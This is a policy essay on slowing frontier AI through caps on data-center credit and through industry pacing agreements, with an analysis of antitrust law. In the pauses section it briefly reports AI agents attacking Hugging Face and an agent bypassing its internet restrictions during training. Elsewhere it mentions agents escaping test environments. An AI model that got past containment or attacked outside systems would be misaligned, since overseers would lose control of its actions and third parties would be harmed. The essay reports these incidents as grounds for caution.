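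### Who pays for the buildout

The biggest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their data centers out of profits, but that is getting harder. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

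Morgan Stanley expects the data center buildout to cost $3.2 trillion through 2028, with about $1.75 trillion (55%) coming from credit markets, according to *资本关键时刻来临？* (龙), an article on a Chinese finance site. No single source breaks down the whole buildout, so the table combines several estimates.

| Source of money | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Company cash and other non-credit funding | $1.45 trillion | Through 2028 |
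| All borrowing | $1.75 trillion | Through 2028 |
| Private credit | $700 billion | 2026–2028 |
| Asset-backed securities | $150 billion | 2025–2028 |
| Hyperscalers' bonds | Over $305 billion | 2026 |
| Leases | $195 billion | 2027 |
| Large US banks' exposure | Close to $1 trillion | Outstanding in 2026 |

The figure for company cash is what remains of the $3.2 trillion. The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* cites Morgan Stanley for the estimate of private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks. The estimate for asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors from a pool of rents or loans, comes from an older Morgan Stanley forecast, made in July 2025. Chips are awkward collateral for such bonds because they lose value quickly, and the bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach compared long-term bonds backed by chips to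 a 30-year security backed by bananas.

The estimates can't be added up, because the same dollar can appear several times. A bank may lend to a private credit fund, which lends to a developer, which builds a data center and leases it to Meta. The banks' exposure also includes loans to utilities and to large technology firms in general.

Leases hide much of the borrowing. When Meta signs a long lease on a data center, the developer can use the promised rent to get a construction loan, but Meta doesn't count the lease as debt until it starts. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Federal Reserve found that seven large technology companies had signed over $1 trillion of leases that hadn't started yet and over $2 trillion of other contracts and guarantees. The companies' ordinary debt should pass $800 billion by the end of the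 year.

The share of 2026 AI investment financed by borrowing depends on which debt one counts. Morgan Stanley puts this year's total AI investment, including leases, at about $980 billion, according to 张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！*. The hyperscalers' bonds equal 31% of that total. The Fed counts more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, or 69%. The true share is uncertain because companies use some new bonds to repay old ones, and some of this debt pays for things other than data centers.

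### Warnings without limits

In December 2025, the Bank of England expected outside investors to fund about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following five years, mostly through debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Hyperscalers' bonds now make up about 8% of borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

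The report's summary proposes no limit on AI lending. Milliken and Seers write in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, on the day the report came out, the Bank instead announced plans to reduce capital requirements for British lenders that focus on the domestic market. A deputy governor said that preparing for a change in investors' mood about AI was "a very live part of our supervision".

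The Fed was equally cautious. In its autumn survey, 87% of 23 financial firms and advisers named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The Fed responded with "close monitoring" (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey*). Three days later, Fed governor Michael Barr warned that a reversal in AI investment could lead to fire sales, in which forced selling lowers prices and makes other investors sell too. But he also said that policymakers don't target the level of financial markets, and that direct losses worried him less because debt still funds only a limited part of the boom (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*).

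Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expected AI companies to rely more on debt and private credit but called the risks to financial stability moderate (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, *Financing the AI boom*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund has identified 14 circular financing arrangements among chip suppliers, lenders and AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026). In a typical one, a chip maker invests in a startup that uses the money to buy the investor's chips. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published a report on AI in October 2025, but it dealt with banks' own use of AI.

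None of these warnings and analyses includes a proposed cap on data center credit, and the moratorium and tax proposals in Congress don't include one either.

### How regulators could restrict AI loans

The most direct tool is an exposure limit. Large American banks already can't have more than 25% of their core capital at risk with one borrower. But a bank with $200 billion of such capital could still risk $50 billion on each of five AI builders, such as Oracle, for a total of $250 billion, more than all its core capital. To restrain the buildout, regulators would need to limit lending to the whole sector. The limit would have to include loans to private credit funds that finance data centers, or banks could avoid it by lending through those funds.

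Regulators could also raise capital charges, which set how much of a loan a bank must fund with its shareholders' money. Suppose a bank makes a $1 billion loan and the requirement rises from 10% to 15%. The bank then needs another $50 million from shareholders. If they expect a 12% return and deposits cost 5%, the change costs the bank

$50 million × (12% − 5%) = $3.5 million a year

The higher capital charge adds 0.35 percentage points to the loan's interest rate. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy chips and rents them out, has about $35.6 billion of debt and paid $640 million of interest in the second quarter of 2026. An extra 0.35 points on all its debt would raise its interest bill by about 5%. Even if banks had to fund the entire loan with shareholders' money, the rate would rise by only 6.3 points. A higher capital charge makes banks safer, but it's a weak way to slow builders who expect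 large profits.

Lending guidance is quicker, because officials can tell banks what they consider too risky without issuing a formal rule. In 2013, American regulators warned banks about loans that left a company owing more than six times its annual earnings. For data centers, regulators might similarly advise banks not to lend against rent from a tenant with weak credit, or not to assume that chips will hold their value for more than a few years.

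Under an existing risk retention rule, a company that creates asset-backed securities must generally keep 5% of the risk, or $50 million on a $1 billion deal. Raising the share to 20% would tie up $200 million and make each deal less attractive, but the rule wouldn't affect ordinary corporate bonds, which hyperscalers use much more than asset-backed securities.

Insurers and private funds need separate rules. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold some of the riskier data center debt. American states regulate insurers and could require them to hold more capital against such debt. Business development companies, a type of fund that lends to smaller firms, may borrow up to $2 for each dollar of their own, so a fund with $1 billion of its own money can lend $3 billion. If Congress restored the $1 limit that applied until 2018, the same fund could lend only $2 billion.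 Many other private funds have no comparable borrowing limit.

### What halving new loans would do

A credit rule cuts spending by the borrowed share, times the reduction in loans, times the part of the loss that other funding doesn't replace. If companies borrow 30% of what they spend, a rule halves new loans, and nothing replaces them, the result is

30% × 50% × 100% = 15%

The table also uses Morgan Stanley's 55% figure and shows what happens if companies replace half of the missing loans with cash, new shares or money from other lenders. The delays are calculated by assuming, as for the chip tax, that computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year.

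| Share borrowed | Missing loans replaced | Fall in spending | Delay in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 15% | 2.0 months |
| 30% | Half | 7.5% | 1.0 month |
| 55% | None | 27.5% | 4.0 months |
| 55% | Half | 14% | 1.9 months |

The 15% is a maximum only if companies still spend all of their own money. If a lender that was going to pay for 80% of a building backs out, the whole project can stop, and the developer may not spend its own 20%. But a rich company would usually move that money to another project.

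### Cash-rich companies and newer builders

Limiting credit would burden some companies much more than others. Suppose Google borrows 20% of the money it spends and a newer competitor borrows 80%. Halving their loans would cut Google's spending by 10% and the competitor's by 40%, and Google could more easily replace the lost money.

CoreWeave is close to the second case. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $2.6 billion and spent $9.4 billion on equipment and buildings, most of it borrowed. Its interest expense equaled about a quarter of its revenue.

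Oracle is larger but also depends on lenders. It has $125.3 billion of borrowings, $37.1 billion of cash and securities, and $288 billion of data center leases that haven't started. Insuring $1 million of Oracle's debt against default costs around $18,000 a year, compared with $3,000 to $8,000 for the other hyperscalers. EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's strategists expect the four biggest hyperscalers to keep investing as planned despite higher borrowing costs, while companies with lower credit ratings may have to spend less.

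A strict credit rule would probably slow OpenAI more than Google DeepMind, because OpenAI rents much of its capacity from Oracle and other companies that borrow heavily, while Google pays for its own. Anthropic rents a lot of its capacity from Google and Amazon. When chips are scarce, Microsoft might buy the ones CoreWeave can't afford, in which case total computing capacity would fall by less than the table suggests.

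### China's limits on property developers

China has shown that credit rules can cut construction drastically. In August 2020, its central bank and housing ministry told a group of large property developers to meet three tests, which became known as the "three red lines":

- Liabilities, not counting money from homes sold in advance, could be at most 70% of assets.
- Debt minus cash could be no larger than the owners' equity.
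- Cash had to cover all short-term debt.

A developer that passed all the tests could increase its debt by up to 15% a year. The limit was 10% for a developer that failed one test, 5% for two and zero for three. From 2021, China also capped the share of each bank's lending that could go to property, including mortgages. The cap for the largest banks was 40%.

Bank loans to developers fell by about 13% in 2021 and another 25% in 2022. New construction starts fell from 2.24 billion square meters in 2020 to 1.21 billion in 2022 (down 46%) and 0.74 billion in 2024 (down 67% from 2020). Credit rules weren't the only cause, since lockdowns kept buyers at home and the population had begun to shrink, but few policies anywhere have reduced building so much so quickly.

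The side effects were severe. Evergrande, a developer with more than $300 billion of liabilities, defaulted in December 2021. Chinese developers usually sell apartments before building them, and in 2022 buyers at hundreds of unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Local governments depend on selling land, and their revenue from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. The authorities began to rescue developers in November 2022, but construction kept falling.

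Some developers also evaded the tests by moving debt into joint ventures, paying suppliers late, or selling investment products to the public. AI companies could easily do the same, because they already finance many data centers through separate entities.

The 15% allowance would be strict for AI companies. Seven companies with a combined $800 billion of debt could add $120 billion in a year, much less than the $305 billion of bonds that hyperscalers are issuing in 2026, though some of those bonds repay old debt. But Microsoft and Google have far more cash than a typical Chinese developer had, so they could keep building. The Chinese case is therefore a better guide to what would happen to CoreWeave than to the industry as a whole. To avoid a collapse like Evergrande's, a government could phase in the limits over several years and exempt data centers that are nearly finished.

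### Would slower building soften a crash?

Some economists now want a slower buildout for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. In The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, argues that AI spending is far ahead of any plausible revenue. If investors lose patience, he thinks the damage could be considerably worse than after the dot-com boom. He favors pausing construction for less than a year, perhaps only six months, to give earnings time to catch up, and admits that this would reduce construction jobs.

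A credit limit fits this argument better than a construction pause, because it would reduce the debt directly. According to the Fed, companies have borrowed about $68 billion a month for advanced computing this year. If a rule halved that borrowing, lenders would have about $34 billion less at risk when a crash came for each month the rule had been in force, ignoring refinancing.

Others expect no crash, or a mild one. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reports that John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in August that he didn't see a bubble and wasn't very worried about the borrowing, because the companies have high earnings. In the same article, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo notes that, relative to the economy, the data center buildout is still less than half the size of the 2000s housing boom. Bivens, of the Economic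 Policy Institute, thinks share prices look like a bubble but considers the danger from fragile financing much harder to assess than the direct effects of lower spending and falling share prices.

The rule itself could also start the crash. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that without data centers the US would basically be in a recession. A sudden halt in lending could cause one. A builder that needs to refinance old loans might also default, even if its data centers were full. CoreWeave has about $15 billion of debt due through 2028. A rule that limited new projects but let companies refinance existing debt would avoid some of this damage.

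People who want to slow AI have reason not to rely too much on the bubble argument. A crash would probably slow the buildout for years, as one did for telecom networks after 2000, though surviving AI companies could then buy chips and buildings cheaply. If a credit limit prevented the crash, companies might have more computing capacity in 2032 than they would have had after a crash, and Bernstein would consider that a success.

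### Whether regulators may slow a technology

Bank regulators can restrict loans that endanger banks, but they have no general mandate to decide which technologies are developing too fast. Congress has told the Fed to pursue stable prices and high employment. Judge calls financial stability the Fed's "de facto third mandate" and complains that its chairman, Kevin Warsh, left it out when he announced a task force on AI.

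A rule based on financial stability could limit AI loans as a side effect, but only until the loans were safe. It would not cover a profitable company that pays cash for a dangerous training run, because that company poses no threat to any bank. If the Fed made the rule stricter than financial risks justified, data center builders would sue and have a good case.

Congress could give the Fed a wider mandate, as it has before. The Credit Control Act of 1969 allowed the president to authorize the Fed to restrict any kind of credit to control inflation. President Carter used it in March 1980. Consumers cut their borrowing much more than officials had expected, and the economy shrank at an annual rate of about 8% that spring, although very high interest rates also contributed. The Fed removed the controls by July, and Congress let the law expire in 1982.

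Policymakers currently lean toward looser rules. Besides the Bank of England's plans, the US has been discussing lower bank capital requirements, which Barr warned in June could create a "sugar high" of credit and encourage excessive risks (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

### When lending leaves the banks

The 2013 guidance on risky corporate loans shows how lending can move beyond the reach of bank regulators. In a New York Fed study, Kim, Plosser and Santos found that the most closely supervised banks reduced these loans, especially after officials clarified the guidance in 2014. Lenders outside the banking system took over much of this lending and borrowed more from banks to do it, so some of the risk returned to the banks in a form that was harder to see.

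The same would probably happen with data centers, where private lenders are already important. Nvidia has signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, KKR and others that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, and it may guarantee up to $125 billion of that. A limit on bank loans would make these investors more valuable to builders. The investors might charge higher interest, which would stop some projects, but the companies with the best prospects would pay it.

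To cover every lender, regulators would need the cooperation of state insurance officials, securities regulators and foreign governments, since a Japanese bank or a Gulf investment fund can also lend to a data center in Texas. Even limits on every lender wouldn't restrict the money that companies raise by selling shares. Anthropic's unspent $131 billion would buy about four million H100s at $31,000 each, if the company could find that many chips and the space to house them.

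## Agreements among AI companies to slow down

A credit limit hardly affects a company that pays with its own money, but it can still choose to slow down. In 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies said publicly that the industry should do so. But each company has a strong reason to let the others slow down first, and American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to produce less.

### Calls for a slower pace

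In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The employees who signed the July letter wanted the government's help, so they weren't proposing a private deal among their employers.

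In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators about as much access as employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't want to stop training them.

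Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with him the same day. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release delays customers' access, but the company can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

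### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI had paused some work before Amodei's essay. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

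Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, points out that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that the company released two new models on November 9. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because it also mentioned the delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

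These pauses temporarily restrict how the companies use their chips, but they don't limit how many chips they can have. If Anthropic's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, it grows by 12% in six weeks. A training run that would have taken 90 days in November then takes about 81 days in January, so the company recovers nine of the 42 days it lost. During the pause, it can use its chips to run experiments or serve customers.

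Amodei's second step could limit compute more directly. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies might coordinate on how much compute they use for training, how they structure training runs, and how far they use AI to improve AI. A limit on training compute would resemble the quotas the AI Futures Project proposed, except that the companies would set the limits themselves.

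### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

On November 30, Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and regulate the pace of frontier AI as a whole. He again rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

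Amodei recommends a speed limit under which every company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. This is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security research, and may lengthen it over time.

The table compares the research ability of the newest model a company is allowed to use with that of the newest model it has, assuming ability rises steadily.

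| Wait | Ability doubles every year | Ability doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 63% |
| 90 days | 84% | 50% |
| Nine months | 59% | 13% |

A two-week wait makes little difference even when progress is very fast. A ninety-day wait makes a moderate difference, but only if AI is already greatly speeding up its own development. There is some evidence that it is, since METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei argues that a short wait at least prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic also learns how to apply such a rule before a law requires one. But without a law, the company can decide for itself which research counts as safety work.

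### Why each company gains by breaking an agreement

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they go at the same speed, each gets half. If one races while the other paces itself, the racer gets $80 billion and the other $20 billion. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, so each company that races costs both of them $10 billion in expected losses. The table shows what each company ends up with, in billions of dollars.

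| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A races** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If company B keeps the agreement, company A gets $70 billion by racing and $50 billion by keeping it too. If B races, A gets $30 billion by racing and $10 billion by keeping the agreement. Either way, A gains $20 billion by racing. B is in the same position, so both race and get $30 billion each, although each would have got $50 billion if both had kept the agreement.

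This result depends on how large the expected losses are. Racing wins a company an extra $30 billion of the market, so a company that expected to lose more than that from its own racing would pace itself without any agreement. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would say the expected harm is far greater, but most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, which may ignore it. Each company may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

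### Penalties and monitoring

A penalty removes the temptation to cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the size of the penalty, is more than the $20 billion gain. The penalty has to be over $22 billion if evaluators catch 90% of cheaters, over $40 billion if they catch half, and over $200 billion if they catch a tenth. A company might not be able to pay a penalty that large, so good monitoring matters more than harsh punishment.

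Rivals can also punish a cheater by racing again. Suppose the table's figures are for one year, and B takes a year to notice that A is cheating. A gains $20 billion that year but loses $20 billion in every later year, because both companies now get 30 instead of 50. Cheating is a bad deal if A cares about those later years. If B notices after three months, A gains only about $5 billion. The threat of a renewed race won't deter A if it expects to win for good within the year, for example by building an AI that improves itself. An agreement is therefore most likely to fail when the danger it was meant to prevent is closest.

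Embedded evaluators could make cheating easier to notice if companies gave them enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies have done some good things but haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators' independence is another problem. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that one of its funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

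Companies outside the agreement can benefit from it without cheating. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slows, Chinese companies will have less to copy, so they would slow down too, though probably by less. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on compute or automated research, but probably not all of it. That is more encouraging for a short slowdown than for an open-ended one, since China can also develop its own methods.

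### Per se illegality, the rule of reason and ancillary restraints

For American companies, the measures that would keep them to an agreement may also prove that it is illegal. Felstead points out that commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties all help establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains someone, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways to decide what is unreasonable.

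Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the standard example. Agreements among competitors to cut output are usually illegal per se too, because making less of something tends to raise its price. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

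An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is part of a larger legitimate project and reasonably necessary for it. A restraint that is not part of such a project is called naked. Suppose two AI companies set up a joint laboratory to test their unreleased models, and each promises not to use what it learns about the other's model in its own products. That promise restricts competition, but without it neither company would hand over its model. A court would normally judge the promise under the rule of reason.

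An agreement among competitors that does nothing but restrict competition, known as a naked restraint, violates US antitrust law even if it serves a good cause. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused to take new cases defending poor people until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might well have given poor defendants better lawyers, but the Court treated the boycott as illegal per se, meaning illegal without weighing its benefits.

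Executives can go to prison for up to ten years for a criminal antitrust violation, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. State attorneys general can sue even when the federal government has decided not to.

### Engineers who wouldn't discuss prices

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the closest American precedent for a safety pause. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

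The Court said that even under the rule of reason, judges ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, so it didn't examine whether the code made buildings safer. Congress has already decided that competition is good, and anyone who thinks it is too dangerous in a particular industry has to persuade Congress. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

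AI companies could point to differences between a pause and the engineers' rule. The rule covered simple projects as well as risky ones, and it protected the engineers' fees. A pause that began only when a model failed a specific test would be much narrower. Most victims of an AI disaster would also not be customers of any AI company, so they couldn't protect themselves by buying a safer product. Felstead thinks a court might treat such a pause more leniently for these reasons, but no court has yet decided the question.

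### Irish beef and German diesel cars

European law gives two further precedents. In 2002, Ireland's ten main beef processors formed a society to cut the industry's capacity by about 25%, because many plants were half empty. Some processors would close, and the others would compensate them. Those that closed would promise not to process beef in Ireland for two years and to keep their land out of the business for five. Those that remained would pay €2 for each animal up to their usual number and €11 for each one above it, so expanding would be expensive.

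In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this plan had the object of restricting competition. This is the European equivalent of a per se rule, so the authorities don't have to show that prices rose. The processors' argument that their industry was in crisis made no difference at this stage. European law still lets companies defend such an agreement if they prove that it makes production more efficient or advances technology, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are necessary, and that enough competition remains. The case went back to the Irish courts, and the society gave up in 2011.

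In the second case, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met from 2009 to 2014 to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should be able to drive between refills. The European Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had agreed not to compete on it. In 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

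Unlike the carmakers, which agreed to clean emissions less well than they could have, AI companies say they want to be safer than competition allows. But a shared limit on model capabilities would still restrict technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did. A shared safety standard can have the same defect if every company agrees to run exactly the same tests, because none then has a reason to run better ones. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as a common design for the opening used to refill AdBlue. Common test methods for AI would probably be just as acceptable, provided each company could still do more.

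### A safety pause and a pact to build less

A pact among Amazon, Microsoft and Google to build fewer data centers would closely resemble the Irish beef plan. The three companies rent out computing capacity, so they would be agreeing to limit what they sell. An American court would very likely hold the pact illegal per se as a naked output restriction.

The companies could also make a lot of money from such an agreement. If customers who rent chips respond to prices like the chip buyers in the earlier tax example, a 20% cut in capacity would raise prices by 25% to 110%. The companies' revenue would stay the same at the low end of that range, with fewer data centers to pay for, and rise by 68% at the high end. Most of the customers paying these prices would have nothing to do with frontier AI, which makes safety an even weaker excuse for the agreement.

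A pause triggered by a dangerous model has a better chance. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume work once they have found ways to reduce the danger.

The legal risk depends on what the companies promise and to whom. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. If the companies sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court could treat it as an ordinary agreement to cut output. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That is easier to defend, though one company's failed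 test would still reduce what another company produces.

The auditor's scheme might count as an ancillary restraint if the companies really ran a joint testing program and the pause was a necessary part of it. They would have to explain why they couldn't test jointly without also pausing. They could argue that no company would admit to finding a dangerous capability if rivals could use the delay to overtake it. This argument is fairly good, but companies could cite the same fear of rivals to justify almost any cartel, so a court might not accept it.

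### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers say the companies largely reached a deal to slow down through their public statements on September 12, and that slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable.

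According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They give up little by saying so, because the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Competitors are allowed to copy each other's behavior, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement behind the similar behavior. A chief executive who answers an essay with "I agree" hasn't obviously promised anything, and Musk said that research was unlikely to slow. The plaintiffs have better evidence from OpenAI. Altman wrote that the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin,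 and its top lobbyist said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

The potential damages are large enough to worry a company's lawyers. If ten million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 10% less to them, they lose $240 million in a year, which a court would triple to $720 million. But the customers would find it hard to prove what a model that nobody built would have been worth.

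In late October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

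### Joint research and review letters

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge their joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time owe actual rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. A joint laboratory that tested models for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify, but an agreement to pause couldn't, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress allow temporary, reviewable output limits that are clearly linked to a specific danger.

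Companies can also describe their plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it intends to sue, a procedure called a business review. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A favorable reply would reassure executives, but the department can change its mind, and customers or states could still sue.

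General guidance would be quicker for the companies because they wouldn't have to apply for it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. A 2014 statement from the two agencies already covers sharing technical information about cyberattacks. AI companies could rely on it to warn each other that agents had escaped from a test environment, but not to agree on how fast to train.

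### A government-sponsored agreement

The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Section 708 of the act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when it finds a possible direct threat to national defense. In 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical equipment.

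A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including those of private plaintiffs. This protects the company much more than a review letter does. Government officials must sponsor and monitor the meetings. The attorney general must also consult the chairman of the FTC and then find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose.

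The government could argue that AI agents able to take over the internet threaten national defense. But it has mainly used these agreements to increase supply or speed up delivery, so an agreement to produce less would be unusual and someone would probably challenge it. The administration would also have to want one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. And American approval wouldn't bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

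Informal encouragement from officials offers no such protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price and later said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1940 because only Congress could have exempted them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, is voluntary and isn't a law. Companies that cited it to defend an agreed slowdown could lose for the same reason.

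### New legislation

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by ordering companies to slow down. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, so a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. A law would be better than a private agreement for a lasting slowdown, because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate and the government could fine violators.

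Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to start setting standards in the meantime. In his September essay, he asked the government to mediate their talks, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

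Antitrust officials from both parties have been skeptical. Ferguson compared regulation combined with an exemption to digging a moat. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division at the time, said legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. Kanter is probably right about sharing test results or warnings, but his point doesn't help companies that want to agree to limit training, which is the kind of cooperation that would slow AI.

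### Is safety cover for a cartel?

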